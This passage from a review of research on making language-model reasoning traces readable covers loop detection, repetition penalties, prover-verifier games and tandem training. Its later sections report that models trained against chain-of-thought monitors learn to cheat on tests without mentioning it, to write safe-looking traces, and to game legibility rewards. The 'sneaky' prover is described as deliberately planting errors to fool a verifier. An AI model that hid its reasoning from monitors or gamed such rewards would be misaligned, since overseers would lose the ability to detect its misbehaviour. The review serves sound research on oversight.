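Even that would mean a lot of false alarms in everyday use, because most real traces don't loop, whereas the test contained similar numbers of looping and normal traces. For Phi-4-reasoning, the detector caught 74 per cent of loops and flagged 28 per cent of normal traces. At those rates, if 5 per cent of real traces looped, it would catch 37 of the 50 loops in every 1,000 traces and wrongly flag 266 of the 950 normal traces, so about seven in eight alarms would be false.

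The response to an alarm therefore has to be mild. Duan and colleagues insert a sentence such as "Conclude now and provide the answer." When they did this after a sentence had repeated three times, the 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation finished its trace within 4,000 tokens in 80 per cent of cases. Acting on the early warning raised the figure to 88 per cent. For numerical loops, where they waited for 20 repetitions, the figure ranged from 58 to 80 per cent across models.

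These figures count finished traces, not correct answers. An instruction to conclude would have helped Qwen3-32B on the puzzle about liars and truth-tellers, because the model had already found both solutions. A model that loops because it can't find the next step would only be guessing if it were told to conclude.

### Changing what reinforcement learning reinforces

A developer can also avoid reinforcing bad attempts, which requires an automatic way to spot them. *ShortOPD* (2026) compares each of the last 512 tokens of an attempt with the token a fixed distance earlier, trying distances from 1 to 10. If nearly all match, the attempt ends in a loop. This test misses loops of whole paragraphs. *Demystifying OPD* (2026) compresses the end of a long attempt and flags the attempt if the text shrinks more than tenfold, which should catch longer loops too.

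Penalising repetition during training can stop a model from collapsing into loops. *AdaThink-Med* (2025) describes training Llama-3.1-8B on medical questions with a reward that also adjusts the length of its responses. Without a penalty for repeated runs of words, the model learned to fill its allowance of 1,024 tokens with loops, and its accuracy was 13.3 per cent. With the penalty, its responses averaged 64 tokens and its accuracy was 55.6 per cent, about a percentage point lower than with ordinary GRPO training. The Qwen2.5 models in the same project didn't need the penalty, so the looping is partly due to a weakness of the Llama model.

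The form of the penalty matters, though. *Bayesian Repetition Penalty* describes a method that adds a penalty for repeated tokens directly to the training loss. The model learned to use rare words instead, which reduced repetition but made the text disjointed. A developer who trains against loops this way may get something closer to gibberish.

The best-documented remedy for token soup is the filter for rare, unlikely tokens that Meta's team used on its coding model, but the team published no figures on the filter's drawbacks.

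Repetition that appears during reinforcement learning can also be reduced afterwards by fine-tuning. *ROSS* (2026) describes a Qwen3.5-4B model that kept restating its final answer after mathematics training. It wrote the boxed answer at least five times in 84.5 per cent of its responses, and the typical response ran to the limit of 16,384 tokens. Doubling the limit didn't improve its scores, because the model used the extra tokens to repeat an answer it had already derived correctly. Fine-tuning it on selected parts of its own attempts cut the share of such responses to 21.5 per cent and the median length to 9,820 tokens.

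A KL penalty, which limits how far training moves the model from its starting point, is a less targeted remedy. In Jiao and colleagues' tests, the version strong enough to make traces more predictable lowered accuracy by more than five points.

Other rewards target a specific quality in the trace, such as keeping to one language. *Magistral* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from Mistral AI, reports that training without language constraints often produced coherent mixtures of English, Chinese and Russian. Mistral translated a tenth of its English problems into six other languages and added 0.1 to the reward when the whole conversation was in one language. The model then rarely switched languages, and its reasoning scores did not drop noticeably. DeepSeek's model performed slightly worse with a similar reward, so any loss seems to be small.

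In separate training runs, Yu and colleagues added each of their two scores to the reward. One score measures how well the trace alone points to its answer, and the other measures how much the model's answer depends on the trace. To save computation, they measured that dependence at ten points in the trace instead of at every token. Training on either score generally improved the other as well, without lowering accuracy. Neither reward reliably helped on tasks the model could hardly do, because rewarding clear steps gives the model no information about what the steps should be.

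### Starting from readable traces

Reinforcement learning tends to keep a model near its starting point, so it helps to begin with a model that already writes clearly. To get one, Yu and colleagues asked o3-mini to explain each solution as if teaching a student, then trained a small Qwen model on the explanations but not on the final answers. With only two or eight examples, a score of how much the answer depends on the trace ended at roughly 0.2 to 0.3, compared with about 0.05 with no examples. Larger sets also raised accuracy on these tasks.

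A model risks copying whatever is in its training examples. Fine-tuning on traces seems to have made o3's repeated words worse, and Kou and colleagues showed that models pick up "wait" in the same way. Developers who reuse an older model's traces therefore have good reason to filter them. DeepSeek filtered R1-Zero's traces, but nobody has published a comparison of the same model trained with and without such a filter.

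Duan and colleagues point out that standard filters for duplicate text catch exact repeats but miss a trace that restates the same thought in new words. If a strict filter would leave too little to train on, paraphrasing the traces may be better. Paraphrasing did little harm in Fabien Roger's experiment, though his traces were already readable.

### Training for a weaker reader

OpenAI researchers were working on checkable reasoning before the company released its first reasoning model. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics, rewarding it only for correctness. Its solutions got longer because it solved each problem in several ways. They later became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. People who had 45 seconds to judge a solution made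 nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on those from less heavily trained versions of the model.

To prevent this, the team trained two models against each other. The prover wrote solutions, and the verifier, which had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute, estimated whether each was correct. In each round, the team first trained the verifier on a mixture of right and wrong solutions. It then rewarded the prover for convincing the verifier, with right solutions in a "helpful" role and wrong ones in a "sneaky" role. The next verifier learned from those wrong solutions, so the same tricks were less likely to fool it.

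One problem says that Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. A sneaky solution multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, to get 15 for Shawna and 75 for her father. The rest of the arithmetic is correct, so a hurried reader could miss the error. The verifier has to follow the steps to detect such errors, and the helpful prover does best when its steps are easy to follow.

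By the end of training, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's, and the prover had become much better at mathematics. But it improved only half as much as it did when rewarded for correctness alone, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). This may be partly because the version that worked best for legibility gave a reward of −1 to any solution that convinced the verifier less than average, even if it was correct.

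The verifier's size also mattered. One ten times smaller made training unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. One as large as the prover led to solutions that were accurate but also hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suggest avoiding the loss in accuracy by separating the model's reasoning from the proof it presents. That would help a user who only wants to check an answer, but not anyone who monitors the reasoning itself.

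### Writing with a weaker partner

In tandem training, a weaker model writes parts of the stronger model's solution instead of judging it. West, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Tandem Training for Language Models*, call a solution intelligible to a weaker model if that model can take over at random points without making the solution fail. They paired a Llama 2 model that had learned to write its sums in a notation with double angle brackets with an ordinary Llama 2 chat model that never used the notation. Within 20 updates, the share of the first model's solutions with the brackets fell from 99 per cent to zero, although no part of the reward was based on them. The first model stayed more accurate than its partner.

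Jiao and colleagues adapted the method to the kind of training that produces reasoning models. Their version, from June 2026, works as follows:

1. The developer makes two copies of one model, in this case Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Training changes the first copy, the senior, and leaves the second, the junior, as it is.
2. The two write each solution together. Both read everything written so far, and a virtual coin flip at each new word decides which of them continues. Formulas can run on for a long time without a new word, so there the coin also comes up after 32 tokens.
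3. A program checks the final answer and gives the joint solution a single reward.
4. GRPO updates the senior on the tokens it wrote. The junior's tokens influence the reward, but the senior isn't trained to imitate them.

If the senior writes an abbreviation that the junior misreads, the junior's next words will probably be wrong and the attempt is more likely to fail, so training makes the abbreviation less likely. A private code would be hard to maintain because the senior has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of writing any given run of ten words alone. Jiao and colleagues chose to switch between the two at word boundaries because switching at every token would break words apart. If they switched only at the end of a sentence, the senior could keep writing by never ending it.

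Working alone, the tandem-trained senior solved about as many problems as a model with ordinary GRPO training. When each model took turns with the junior, one reasoning step at a time, the tandem-trained model kept 99.8 per cent of its solo score and the ordinary one kept 94.3 per cent. The tandem-trained model's text was also easier for the junior to predict, mainly in steps that depend on earlier text, such as "So L=3 works". Phrases that connect one step to the next, such as "This gives", became rarer with ordinary training but stayed about as common with tandem training as in the junior's text.

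Each tandem training step took about twice as long because two models had to run. The best checkpoint came earlier, though, so total training time was 9.4 hours, compared with 7.8 hours without tandem training.

The results don't prove that the junior understands the senior, because, as Jiao and colleagues note, a joint solution can also succeed when the junior corrects mistakes or works out part of the problem independently. The ordinary model in this experiment wrote very little gibberish, so nobody knows yet how well the method would work on traces like o3's. The junior is also a copy of the starting model, so if that model already wrote sentences about "marinade", the junior could easily continue them.

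### When a trace learns to look good

Developers want readable traces largely because a monitor, usually another language model, can search them for signs of misbehaviour such as cheating on a test. If many traces contain nonsensical passages, the monitor either raises constant false alarms or learns to ignore those passages. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) that reading the trace makes cheating much easier to catch, but that heavy training against such a monitor teaches a model to cheat without writing about it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a model can learn to write safe-looking traces even when training scores only its final output.

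Rewards for legibility carry a similar risk. GPT-4o's illegibility scores, for example, tended to be worse for traces with Chinese text and frequent uses of "wait". A model trained to improve that score could translate the Chinese and drop the hesitation without making its trace any more useful to a monitor. The trace might even become less useful, because hesitation can be a sign that the model is unsure.

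Rewards that depend on whether a reader can use the text are harder to satisfy with style alone, but a model can still game them. Yu and colleagues worried that their model would copy the question into its trace, which would let GPT-4o-mini, the model scoring the traces, solve the problem from the copy, so they also checked the traces with such restatements removed. A model could also game a reward for traces that affect the answer by not settling on an answer until the last line. A developer who uses any of these rewards needs at least one measure of informativeness that isn't used in training.

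| Remedy | Text it targets | Evidence | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | loops of sentences | good, across many models | long traces | more loops of digits in some models |
| Repetition penalties | verbatim loops | mixed | little computation | banned common words, language mixing |
| Early warning and a prompt to conclude | loops of sentences | catches 64 to 76% early | 24 to 34% false alarms | cutting off good reasoning |
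| Penalising or discarding bad attempts | loops, token soup | good in a few training runs | about a point of accuracy in one test | rare words in place of repetition |
| Strong KL penalty | any drift from the starting model | one small model | five points of accuracy | keeps the starting model's odd habits |
| Rewards for useful steps | vague or idle traces | small models, many tasks | extra computation | traces that game the score |
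| Fine-tuning on readable traces | vague traces, mixed languages | good in small models, used for R1 | preparing the examples | copying flaws in the examples |
| Prover-verifier games | solutions that are hard to check | tests with people, one dataset | half the gain in accuracy | a sneaky prover that also fools people |
| Tandem training | private notation, drift from the starting model | small models, mathematics | twice the time per step | keeps the starting model's odd habits |

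None of these studies measured whether a remedy prevents ordinary words from acquiring private meanings. Tandem training might help because its junior model never learns the new meanings, but only on tasks where misreading a word leads to a wrong answer and so affects the reward. Math contest problems give a model little reason to write about "watchers", so a developer would have to include tasks where such words matter and then check, as Schoen and Nitishinskaya did, what the model uses them to refer to.
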